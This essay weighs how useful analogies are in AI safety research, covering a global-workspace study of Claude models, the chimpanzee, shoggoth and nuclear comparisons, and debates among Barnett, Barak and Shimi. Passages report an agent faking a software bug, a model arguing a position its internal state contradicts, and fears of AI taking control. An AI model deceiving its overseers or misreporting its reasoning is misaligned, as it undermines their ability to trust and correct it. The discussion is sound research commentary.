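In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues compared their work to the first use of microscopes, which led biologists to discover cells. They proposed that neural networks are made of features that each detect something meaningful and are connected into circuits. In a network that recognises pictures, they found units that respond to curves, and traced how a unit that detects cars uses input from units that detect wheels and windows. They also noted that one of the three claims in Theodor Schwann's 1839 cell theory, that cells form much as crystals do, was wrong.

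Neuroscience suggested studying single neurons, but this soon caused problems. Many artificial neurons respond to several unrelated things, so the single neuron was often the wrong unit to study. Researchers turned to combinations of neurons instead, using a method that describes each state of a network with a few active features out of a very large set. Neuroscience had also suggested part of this solution. Bruno Olshausen and David Field used a version of the method in 1996 to explain why cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges.

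An ambitious recent analogy comes from a theory of consciousness. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in 1988 that the brain has many specialised processes working separately, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared "global workspace" that all of them can read. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked whether Anthropic's Claude models contain anything similar. They looked for five properties drawn from the theory. Information in a workspace should be easy to put into words, open to deliberate control, used in step-by-step reasoning and usable for many purposes, and it should be only a small part of everything being processed.

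They started with the first property. A language model passes each word of a text through a series of layers, and its state at each layer is a long list of numbers. For every layer ℓ, Gurnee and colleagues calculated

J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

Here h(ℓ, t) is the state at layer ℓ and word position t, and h(final, t′) is the last-layer state at the same or a later position, from which the model predicts the next word. The derivative measures how much a small change in the earlier state would alter the later one. Averaging over a thousand texts removes effects specific to one text and leaves a general tendency to say something. Multiplying a state by J(ℓ), and then by the table the model uses to choose its output, gives a ranked list of words.

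Gurnee and colleagues named the method the Jacobian lens. They used the name J-space for the part of the model's state that can be built from a few of its word patterns.

The words often name things that appear in neither the question nor the answer, such as an intermediate result in a calculation. To check that the words affect the model's behaviour, the researchers altered them. While the model was reading a Spanish passage, they replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. The model then answered "French" when asked which language the passage was in, and gave the franc instead of the peseta when asked for the old currency. But it kept writing fluent Spanish, which suggests that routine next-word prediction doesn't depend on the J-space.

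The workspace idea also led to a prediction that could easily have failed. If a model reasons with things it is ready to say, then changing what it would say about a situation should change how it behaves there, even if nobody asks. The researchers trained a model to give principled answers when interrupted and asked to reflect, then tested it without interruptions. On 27 transcripts in which an agent had faked a software bug, the average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers removed the newly added ethical words from the J-space, the score rose back to 0.22. On a second test, the score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, but the same removal raised it only to 0.23, so something else also contributed to the drop.

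Whether the analogy deserves the credit is unusually well documented, because Anthropic invited outside experts to comment. The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped to develop the brain theory, were the most enthusiastic. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, they and their colleagues argue that rival theories of consciousness give far fewer concrete guidelines about what to look for.

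The neuroscientists also proposed tests that psychologists use on people, and Gurnee's team ran some of them. In one, the model read about croissants, the Louvre and an iron tower, and had to name either the country implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected the model's ability to name the country, but made it fail to avoid the name about five times as often. The neuroscientists' commentary records both the suggestion and the result, so it is better evidence that an analogy produced an experiment than Kekulé's account of his snake.

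Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, gives a reason for caution in the same set of commentaries. He reproduced the main findings on a different company's model and was persuaded that the space exists, but he had already suspected it. A model that solves a problem in several steps has to keep the intermediate results somewhere, and if many parts of the network need them, a common format is efficient. This argument doesn't mention consciousness or brains. Nanda reached part of the same conclusion without the analogy, somewhat as Ludvig Lorenz reached part of Maxwell's conclusion without Maxwell's picture.

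The method has other precursors. Researchers had used a technique called the logit lens for years to read intermediate states through a model's output table, and others had already averaged derivatives over examples.

The resemblance to a brain is also partial. The brain's workspace depends on signals that loop back, while a language model passes information forward through a fixed number of layers. People hold about three or four items in mind, while the J-space holds about 25 active words, which may amount to only about six separate ideas. Researchers from Eleos AI, a nonprofit that studies whether AI systems could be conscious, called the results highly significant but thought the case for a global workspace was not conclusive. If their doubts prove right, the workspace may be another fruitful false analogy.

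The theory probably deserves credit for the choice of properties to test and for several of the experiments, but it is harder to credit it with the lens. Dehaene and Naccache have an interest in their own theory's success, which is a reason to give the experiments more weight than their praise.

### Chimpanzees and aliens

Chimpanzees are stronger than people, but their survival depends on what people decide, because people are better at planning and cooperating. Many writers argue that AI systems more capable than people could leave humanity in the same position. The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls a version of this the gorilla problem.

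The comparison between humans and chimpanzees suggests that control goes to whoever is more capable, and nobody can test that directly without building AI systems more capable than people. In 2023 a team at OpenAI tested a related question by using a weak AI model in place of human supervisors. A model about as capable as GPT-2 labeled examples for training the far stronger GPT-4, which learned to do better than its supervisor, though not as well as it did with correct labels. This experiment is much closer to people supervising a more capable AI than the chimpanzee comparison is, and it didn't depend on that comparison.

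Chimpanzees also had no part in designing humans, and they can't choose what humans learn or look inside human brains. AI developers can do all of these things to some degree. The chimpanzee comparison can still raise the question of who would stay in control, but Alan Turing had already raised it in 1951, when he warned that machines might eventually take control. So far the comparison has mostly been used to explain that worry to other people. Dunbar found that the biologists he studied used their few distant analogies in the same way.

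Maas's survey includes comparisons with aliens under the name "shoggoth", a shapeless monster from H. P. Lovecraft's fiction. People use it to picture a language model as something inhuman wearing a friendly mask, added by the later training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. If they are right, something with an outlook of its own might lie under the mask.

Gurnee and colleagues didn't set out to test this, but some of their results are relevant. They compared Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the version from before its later training. The earlier version's J-space didn't seem to favour any point of view, and the assistant's perspective appeared only after that training. This counts against a hidden character behind the mask, although they admit that such a character would be hard to recognise.

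Other results fit the shoggoth analogy better. The researchers made the finished model begin an answer with an option it had earlier rejected. The word "BUT" became prominent in its J-space, yet in 88% of cases the model went on to argue for the option without objecting. What a model writes can therefore differ from what is going on inside it. However, these experiments came from the workspace theory, not from the shoggoth analogy.

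### Nuclear weapons

The comparison with nuclear weapons draws attention to races between states and the spread of dangerous technology, and it offers existing institutions as models. The International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, inspects nuclear sites to check that countries aren't diverting material to weapons. In 2023 the leaders of OpenAI suggested that the most advanced AI would eventually need a similar agency.

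The analogy also suggests what such an agency might inspect. Bomb makers need enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to produce. Developers of the most capable AI need very large numbers of specialised chips, which only a few companies can make. Researchers have therefore designed ways inspectors might use chips to check what a country has been training. No international agency inspects AI training, so nobody has tested the main proposal.

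The analogy with plutonium is weaker after training, because a finished AI model is a file that a thief can copy any number of times, and plutonium can't be copied. Chips also have many harmless uses.

Maas describes two failures of arms control that supporters of the analogy could learn from. The Outer Space Treaty did not anticipate a later Soviet system that could put nuclear weapons in space without technically placing them in orbit. In the 1990s the United States restricted exports of "high-performance computers" using thresholds based on the assumption that the technology would change much more slowly than it did. A rule for AI based on a fixed amount of computing could become outdated in the same way.

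The computer example also makes it harder to credit the nuclear analogy with chip controls. Governments were restricting exports of powerful computers long before anyone proposed an atomic agency for AI, so they could have extended those restrictions to chips without thinking of uranium. For now, the analogy can be credited with at most a set of proposals and a good question about how one state could verify another's promises.

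### Counting four cases

Judged the same way as atoms and ethers, none of the four analogies has clearly produced a lasting result. The results of the evolution analogy and the brain comparisons are disputed, though the brain comparisons are perhaps closer to a clear success. The other two have produced nothing lasting yet.

Even if the four were a random sample, zero successes in four would be compatible with a success rate of up to 53%. If the two disputed cases counted as successes, the range would be about 7% to 93%. But the sample isn't random. The evolution analogy is included because it led to papers, and the workspace theory is included because an AI company announced a striking result. A team that spent three months looking for something like sleep in a language model, and didn't find it, would probably not have published.

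The filter described earlier already affects the evolution analogy. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction for newcomers, presents human beings as "a famous example" of a learner whose goals differ from those of the process that shaped it. The passage omits the caution in Hubinger and colleagues' footnote. Students will learn the comparison, and few are likely to hear about the analogies AI researchers dropped.

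It is also too early to judge these analogies. Hubinger and colleagues introduced the idea of a mesa-optimizer in 2019, and the workspace result is only a few months old. Kelvin's vortex atom still looked promising after seven years, and somebody counting papers in 1874 would have scored it as a success in explaining atoms. Papers show that an analogy gave researchers something to work on. The work will have produced something lasting if other researchers still use the Jacobian lens, or still need the idea of a mesa-optimizer, when the present models are obsolete.

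Four hand-picked cases are more useful for dividing up credit, because the people involved are alive and their drafts, comments and code still exist. Historians had to argue about Maxwell's intentions from a few letters, but Gurnee's team could still be asked which experiments they would have run without the workspace theory. They may forget if nobody asks soon, since Dunbar's hamster researcher had forgotten his colleagues' analogies within a week.

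To estimate a base rate for fruitful analogies, someone would have to take the twenty or so real comparisons in Maas's survey, add the ones he missed, such as chimpanzees, and record what became of each after ten and thirty years. The list would still omit ideas that nobody repeated, but the person compiling it could not yet know which analogies would prove as fruitful as Maxwell's.

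## How much analogical speculation AI safety can afford

The fifth premise also depends on how much failed speculation AI safety can tolerate. Some writers on AI safety want the field to use far fewer analogies, some want more strange ideas even though most will fail, and others would allow analogies but treat them as weak evidence.

### The case for using fewer analogies

*Against most, but not all, AI risk analogies* (Barnett, 2024) lists ten comparisons people have made when discussing the dangers of AI. Stuart Russell compared advanced AI to a superior alien species, Geoffrey Hinton compared it to nuclear weapons, and the philosopher Joe Carlsmith compared it to an engineered virus. Barnett thinks such comparisons establish almost nothing about how real AI systems will behave, but leave listeners with the impression that somebody has a credible model, even when the speaker only means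 to illustrate a point.

Barnett's main complaint is that people choose their comparisons selectively. Ajeya Cotra, who studies AI risk, said on a podcast that training an AI system was like raising a lion cub or a baby chimpanzee, which may be charming when young but could tear your face off as an adult. Barnett asks why she didn't pick a golden retriever. He accepts that the chimpanzee shows that misalignment, meaning an AI system with goals its makers didn't intend, is possible. But he sees no reason to think it shows misalignment is likely, because the choice of animal determines the answer.

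Barnett says that people use analogies to explain an idea, to evoke a picture, or as one example from a reference class, a set of comparable cases that can supply a base rate. He thinks an analogy can support a prediction only when it is used as part of a reference class, and that anyone using it this way should search for all the relevant cases, including those that evoke a different picture. He is asking for a denominator, the full set of cases, but for predictions about AI rather than for the success rate of analogies.

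In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don't like them* (2023), the computer scientist Boaz Barak criticises comparisons that make AI seem trivial as well as those that make it seem dangerous. He discusses the phrase "stochastic parrot", which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and colleagues had used for language models that stitch words together without reference to meaning. Barak agrees that training rewards a model for predicting the next word, but he compares two sizes of GPT-3, an OpenAI language model from 2020. The larger one was only slightly better at predicting the next word, giving the correct word a typical probability of about 17.7%, against 14% for the smaller one, but it got 94.2% of three-digit subtractions right, against 9.2%.

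Barak also doubts that AI systems will be a new species that dominates people as people dominate chimpanzees. He expects that someone will eventually build an AI that resembles an individual creature, but he doubts that most powerful ones will be like that. He points out that intelligence consists of many skills, and that skills which improved together in human evolution need not do so in machines. He would prefer narrower claims, such as that one aspect of AI resembles something else.

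Both critics use analogies themselves. Barnett describes a future in which AI systems are "born directly into our society" and fill human-shaped roles. Someone objected in a reply that this makes them sound like children, and Barnett answered that he had labelled the passage as a picture, not an argument. Barak thinks a highly intelligent AI would be too sensible to pursue one goal at the expense of everything else, partly because people have learned to diversify their investments and take precautions. He is using an analogy with human beings as evidence about AI.

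These lapses don't make the critics wrong about using analogies as evidence, but they show how hard the practice is to avoid. Neither critic objects to using an analogy to find something to test. Barak says metaphors can be extremely valuable for building intuition and that he uses them in his own research.

### The case for productive mistakes

Adam Shimi, then at the AI safety company Conjecture, defended the heuristic use of analogies in *Productive Mistakes, Not Perfect Answers* (2022). He wouldn't have bet on any existing proposal for alignment, the task of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. But he thought the field was making progress, because research usually advances through ideas that are mostly wrong and partly useful. He recommended trying "weird analogies and connections" and improving them, though he conceded that most of the results would be garbage.

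Shimi supports this with examples from the history of science. Copernicus's sun-centred astronomy at first predicted observations less well than Ptolemy's Earth-centred astronomy. Chemists worked out basic molecular formulas by combining several partly right approaches. Computer science grew out of a dispute about the foundations of mathematics. Einstein built on many unconvincing attempts to reconcile mechanics with electromagnetism, including the idea that moving bodies drag the ether with them.

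Few of these cases are analogies, and all of them are successes. Shimi doesn't count failures, although he expects many. He takes the idea of a productive mistake from the mathematician Goro Shimura, who wrote that his friend Yutaka Taniyama had a gift for making mistakes in the right direction. The two men formulated a conjecture that Andrew Wiles later used to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. But Shimura also wrote that he had tried to imitate Taniyama and found it hard to make good mistakes. If a mathematician as capable as Shimura struggled to do it, Taniyama's example is weak evidence of where other people's mistakes will lead.

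Shimi also quotes the startup investor Paul Graham, who says that practically all of the most successful companies seemed lame at first, and recommends looking at them and explaining why they were better than they seemed. Starting from the most successful companies creates survivorship bias. If 95% of great companies seemed lame at first, and so did 95% of the companies that failed, then an investor can't use that first impression to predict which companies will succeed.

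The same problem affects a later essay, *Science advances one funeral at a time*, which predicts that the most important innovations in alignment will have come from people who pursued ideas that sounded ridiculous at first. This prediction could be true even if 999 out of 1,000 ridiculous ideas are worthless.

Nobody appears to have made the survivorship argument directly about the analogies used in AI safety. The closest anyone came was in a reply to Shimi about research ideas in general. The person replying granted that many great ideas had looked like garbage, but added that "a lot of garbage initially looked like garbage too" and asked whether the great ideas had shared any qualities that people could have recognised at the time. The reply didn't mention analogies or estimate a success rate.

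A better historical case for Shimi's side comes from the study of heat. His series *Becoming Stronger as Epistemologist* includes an essay that calls an analogy the midwife of thermodynamics. The best-known analogy in that subject is Sadi Carnot's 1824 comparison of heat passing through a steam engine to water falling over a mill wheel. Carnot wrongly thought that all the heat came out at the bottom, as the water does, when in fact an engine turns some of its heat into work. But he concluded that the best possible efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which the engine runs, and engineers still rely on this. Carnot's analogy belongs with Maxwell's and Bohr's on the list of fruitful false analogies, but because it is another success, it is subject to the same survivorship bias.

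According to the philosophy preprint *Valuable Misunderstandings*, one person's confusing metaphor can lead to another's fruitful analogy through corrective processes. On this account, a mistake is valuable only where people can correct it. Shimi seems to agree. Two months after praising productive mistakes, he wrote in *Epistemological Vigilance for Alignment* (2022) that nothing hampers science and engineering like unchecked assumptions.

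Other replies to Shimi questioned whether history is a good guide here. One pointed out that AI safety has to solve a particular problem, while historians can credit an idea with solving any problem. Kelvin's vortex atom would do poorly if judged only on the problem it was meant to solve. The relevant success rate is therefore the lower one, which counts only results about the target.

Another reply pointed out that the problem may have no solution. Mathematicians once looked for a general formula that would solve fifth-degree equations using only ordinary arithmetic and roots, and then proved that none exists. A field that assumes its problem is solvable may never look for such a proof. In the pursuit calculation, the chance of a full solution could be zero, and the value of pursuing it would have to come from finding that out in time to do something else. Shimi later said he was open to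 this kind of work.

### The case for treating analogies as weak evidence

A reply to Barnett on the online forum LessWrong proposed a compromise in which people are free to make analogies, but models and reference classes count for more. Anybody can answer an analogy with a counter-analogy, and the two sides should then quickly move on to discussing how each analogy resembles AI and how it differs. The reply treats the difference between an analogy and a reference class as a matter of degree. On this view, a set of cases is a good reference class to the extent that it is undisputed, and if each side keeps proposing a different set, they are only exchanging analogies.

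Comparing AI to chimpanzees or golden retrievers, for example, should not move anyone's estimate very far, because neither is an uncontroversial reference class for AI. But considering both raises the useful question of which animal's upbringing is more like training an AI system. Chris Leong similarly suggested in the replies to Barnett that people should present a rival analogy alongside their own and explain where they think AI falls between the two.

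Another LessWrong reply defended analogies that make one specific point. Physics textbooks compare electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and no student concludes that fields are made of string. On this view, critics should ask whether a comparison supports the speaker's point, not whether AI is more like an alien or a domestic animal, since AI resembles each in some ways and differs in others.

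This is the right test for a stated point, but Barnett is worried about unstated ones. He answered that people on LessWrong object much more to comparisons with domestic animals than to comparisons with aliens, and that the word "alien" suggests a ruthless invader whether or not the speaker intends it. He admitted he was going by memory, and nobody has counted the objections.

Another reply argued that the most natural comparisons need the most care. Almost anyone can see that an alien stands in for something unknown, but someone who compares future AI to today's language models may not notice that they are making a comparison. David Manheim applied this to Barnett's forecast, which Barnett had called a "straightforward extrapolation" of current trends. Manheim objected that Barnett offered no detailed model or concrete predictions, and that an intuition about trends is harder to criticise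 than an explicit analogy.

Of the three approaches, treating analogies as weak evidence is the most defensible for deciding what to believe, because a distant analogy is unlikely to be right. But it doesn't help much in deciding what to work on, which depends on conditions in the field.

### How soon anybody would notice a mistake

Maxwell could check his calculated speed against a published figure for the speed of light. Some AI analogies allow an equally quick check because they concern existing systems. In 2026, Gurnee and colleagues tested the analogy between AI models and the brain's global workspace on finished models, and Neel Nanda reproduced the main findings on another company's model.

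Barak gives an example of a quick check that went against an analogy. He thinks human learning is a better metaphor for training neural networks than statistics is. The metaphor suggests that networks should learn much better from material arranged in order of difficulty, as school pupils do. When he wrote in 2023, he had not seen a convincing demonstration of this. He kept the metaphor but stopped relying on it for that conclusion.

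Nobody can yet check the claim that AI systems more capable than people will treat them as people treat chimpanzees. Barnett's objection is strongest here, but Manheim's reply also applies. The forecast that AI systems will fit smoothly into society can't be checked any sooner, so a rule against relying on untestable claims has to cover optimistic forecasts too.

Many analogies fall in between. OpenAI's experiment, in which a weak model supervised a stronger one, is an imperfect test of whether people could supervise a more capable AI, but such tests can still be worth running. In the earlier example, where a full investigation costs 1 and 2% of analogies are fruitful, a first test that removes nine in ten sterile analogies turns an average loss of about 1 into a gain of about 1.6.

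With a test that removed only half of the sterile analogies, the average gain would still be about 0.4, and removing a little more than a third would be enough to break even. But an experiment on today's systems could miss the most damaging sterile analogies if those fail only for more capable AI.

### What a wrong analogy costs in policy

Physicists who accepted a false picture of the atom lost time, but a government that accepts a false picture of AI may write it into law. Matthijs Maas warns that unexamined analogies can produce ineffective or even dangerous laws, especially once a bad analogy becomes entrenched. The American computer export rules of the 1990s are a small example.

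In the worked example, pursuing an analogy without a first test is worthwhile only if each wrong acceptance loses less than about 10. With the test, each can lose up to about 180. The loss from a law based on a false analogy could plausibly exceed 10, and perhaps 180, if the law lasts for years and is hard to repeal. Testing is therefore more important for an analogy that is likely to reach policymakers than for one that stays in a laboratory.

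One reply to Barnett argued that wrongly believing AI will be safe is a far worse mistake than wrongly believing it will be catastrophic, because everybody may die. The opposite mistake would lose people the benefits of faster progress, and the delay may slightly raise other risks. Anyone who accepts this has a reason to take precautions, but not to believe a frightening analogy, because people can take precautions against a danger they think improbable. The argument also doesn't help people choose between precautions. A wrong comparison with nuclear weapons could lead governments to guard the computer chips and neglect the finished model.

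Policymakers also hear analogies from people trying to persuade them. Leong argues that most people need something concrete, and that whichever side gives up analogies will lose the public argument. He may be right about persuasion, and a good analogy for a well-supported danger does no harm. But people who remember only the analogy can't tell how well supported the danger was.

The chance of wrongly accepting an analogy depends partly on how researchers share their work. If they discuss untested analogies among themselves and give policymakers only the results of tests, they can pursue many more analogies without raising that chance. This separation is hard to maintain in AI safety because researchers often write for the public on the same websites where they discuss ideas with one another.

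### People and time

AI safety has few researchers compared with physics, so a person who spends two years on a fruitless analogy is harder to replace. Shimi's own project at Conjecture had a team of only three people. *Methodological Therapy*, by Shimi, Teixeira and Clothiaux, sets out their plan to improve alignment research by questioning researchers' hidden assumptions about method.

A small field can't easily investigate the 150 analogies it needs to make a success very likely at a base rate of 2%. Suppose a field has 500 researchers, a tenth of them work on analogies, and each full investigation takes one person two years. Investigating all 150 would take them six years. With the first test, which takes about ten weeks per analogy, they would need about sixteen months. The numbers of researchers and years are invented, but any small field would see a similar saving.

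Shimi replies with the good point that each line of research eventually yields less. If 200 people are already working on one method, another person there may contribute very little, so little is lost if that person tries something odd instead. That supports some speculative work, although one reply to him warned that deliberately aiming for variety could produce many wacky approaches whose researchers give up careful thinking too early. Aiming for variety also doesn't spread the risk if most people pursue versions of the same few analogies.

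How long researchers can wait for an analogy to succeed depends on how fast AI advances. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), the AI Futures Project expects AI to begin rapidly improving itself within 2 to 10 years. Others, including the researcher Sayash Kapoor, expect slower progress. In 2022, Shimi worked with a range of 5 to 15 years and called it a tight deadline.

Most of the famous analogies would have missed such a deadline. Hertz produced Maxwell's waves more than 25 years after the vortex paper, and quantum mechanics arrived about twelve years after Bohr's atom. Physicists used Gamow's liquid drop to explain fission about ten years after he proposed it. Almost forty years passed between Taniyama's conjecture, which Shimi cites, and Wiles's proof. All of these ideas except Taniyama's had an earlier partial success, such as Bohr's prediction about helium, so a researcher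 with ten years might have obtained something useful, though the great successes that people remember came later.

A deadline lowers the average value of pursuing analogies, because a fruitful analogy that succeeds too late is worth much less. In the worked example with the first test, pursuit breaks even if about one in five fruitful analogies succeeds in time. Without the test, pursuit is a net loss even if all of them succeed in time. Shimi accepts that science has usually been too slow and wants to speed it up by studying what has held it back. AI systems may also speed up research, though they can't shorten the wait for evidence about systems that nobody has built.

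The table applies these conditions to the worked example at a base rate of 2%. The changes, like the original values, are invented, so only the comparison between them matters.

| Change to the worked example | Average value without a first test | Average value with a first test |
|---|---|---|
| None | −1.0 | +1.6 |
| Each wrong acceptance loses 200 instead of 20 | −18.6 | −0.2 |
| All the work costs three times as much | −3.0 | +1.2 |
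| Half of the fruitful analogies succeed too late to count | −2.0 | +0.6 |
| All three changes together | −21.6 | −1.6 |

With all three changes and a first test, pursuing an analogy breaks even at a base rate of about 5%. If researchers keep untested analogies out of policy, so that wrongly accepting one loses 20 again, the break-even rate falls to about 1.7%. We can't tell from the physics evidence whether the true rate is above or below either figure. Under these conditions, AI safety researchers can probably justify many short tests of odd analogies but only a few long investigations, and they can't justify letting untested analogies guide laws.

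### Four rules for speculating

People who propose an analogy could say in advance what it predicts. This would give those who treat analogies as weak evidence something to weigh, and it would answer Manheim's request for concrete predictions. The prediction has to be one that rival analogies don't share. If the predicted result would appear 90% of the time when an analogy is fruitful and 60% of the time when it is sterile, seeing it raises the chance that the analogy is fruitful from 2% to only 3%. If the 60% were 9% instead, the chance would rise to about 17%.

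The chimpanzee and golden retriever analogies lead to different predictions. A chimpanzee raised by people becomes more dangerous as it grows up, and a golden retriever usually doesn't. The chimpanzee analogy therefore suggests that AI systems with the same training will behave worse as they become more capable, while the dog analogy suggests they will keep behaving well. Researchers could look for either pattern in a series of existing models, though the pattern might change in more capable ones.

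Requiring an analogy to make a prediction would do harm if people did it too early. Many useful ideas start out too vague to predict anything, and Shimi's productive mistakes would be among the first to be rejected. It is better to require a prediction when someone wants to spend months on an analogy than when they first mention it.

Researchers could also agree to drop the analogy if it has produced nothing by a set date. This suits Shimi's position best, because it limits the effort spent on each mistake and leaves time for more of them. A deadline would have helped the physicists who worked on Kelvin's vortex atom, but a 1930 deadline would have ended work on Gamow's liquid drop too soon. Dropping an analogy should therefore mean that nobody funds it for now, and a written account of the problem would let someone else take it up when the evidence changes.

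The person who proposed the analogy shouldn't be the only judge of whether to extend the date. Ending the research also doesn't stop people from repeating the comparison in talks and policy papers. To meet Barnett's concern, they would have to stop using it there too, or say that it had failed.

A public log of failures would help everyone, but it matters most for Shimi's argument, because he claims that enough mistakes turn out to be useful. The log wouldn't have to be complete. In the earlier example, people remembered only 1% of the sterile analogies, which made a true success rate of 2% look like about 50%. If a log raised the share of sterile analogies on record to 25%, the apparent success rate would fall to about 4%.

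Some researchers already write publicly about their mistakes. *Looking back on my alignment PhD*, for example, discusses four years of mistakes before turning to successes. But it begins with mistakes in working habits, such as trying to catch up with better-known researchers. Accounts written afterwards also depend on the writer's memory and willingness to share. A log would work better if researchers entered each analogy when they started working on it, like the funds in the 1977 directory.

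Shimi unintentionally made a small start on such a list in 2022, when he named seven research programmes, stated his doubts about each and explained what he hoped it would contribute. One of them borrows from neuroscience. In 2032, someone could judge all seven against what he wrote. The sample is too small to estimate a success rate, and he chose programmes he found promising, but he chose them before knowing the outcomes.

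The last rule is never to cite Maxwell or Bohr without a denominator, meaning the total number of comparable analogies people tried. Barnett asks for the same thing when people use analogies to predict what AI will do. Taken literally, the rule would stop people from citing Maxwell and Bohr at all, because nobody has the full count. A looser version would apply only to people who cite them to show that speculative analogies are worth pursuing. They would have to add what is known about the failures, for example that the other nine distant analogies listed for atoms and the ether include no clear success. Critics who cite Galileo's barge or Ritter's electric poles would also have to report what is known about the other cases.
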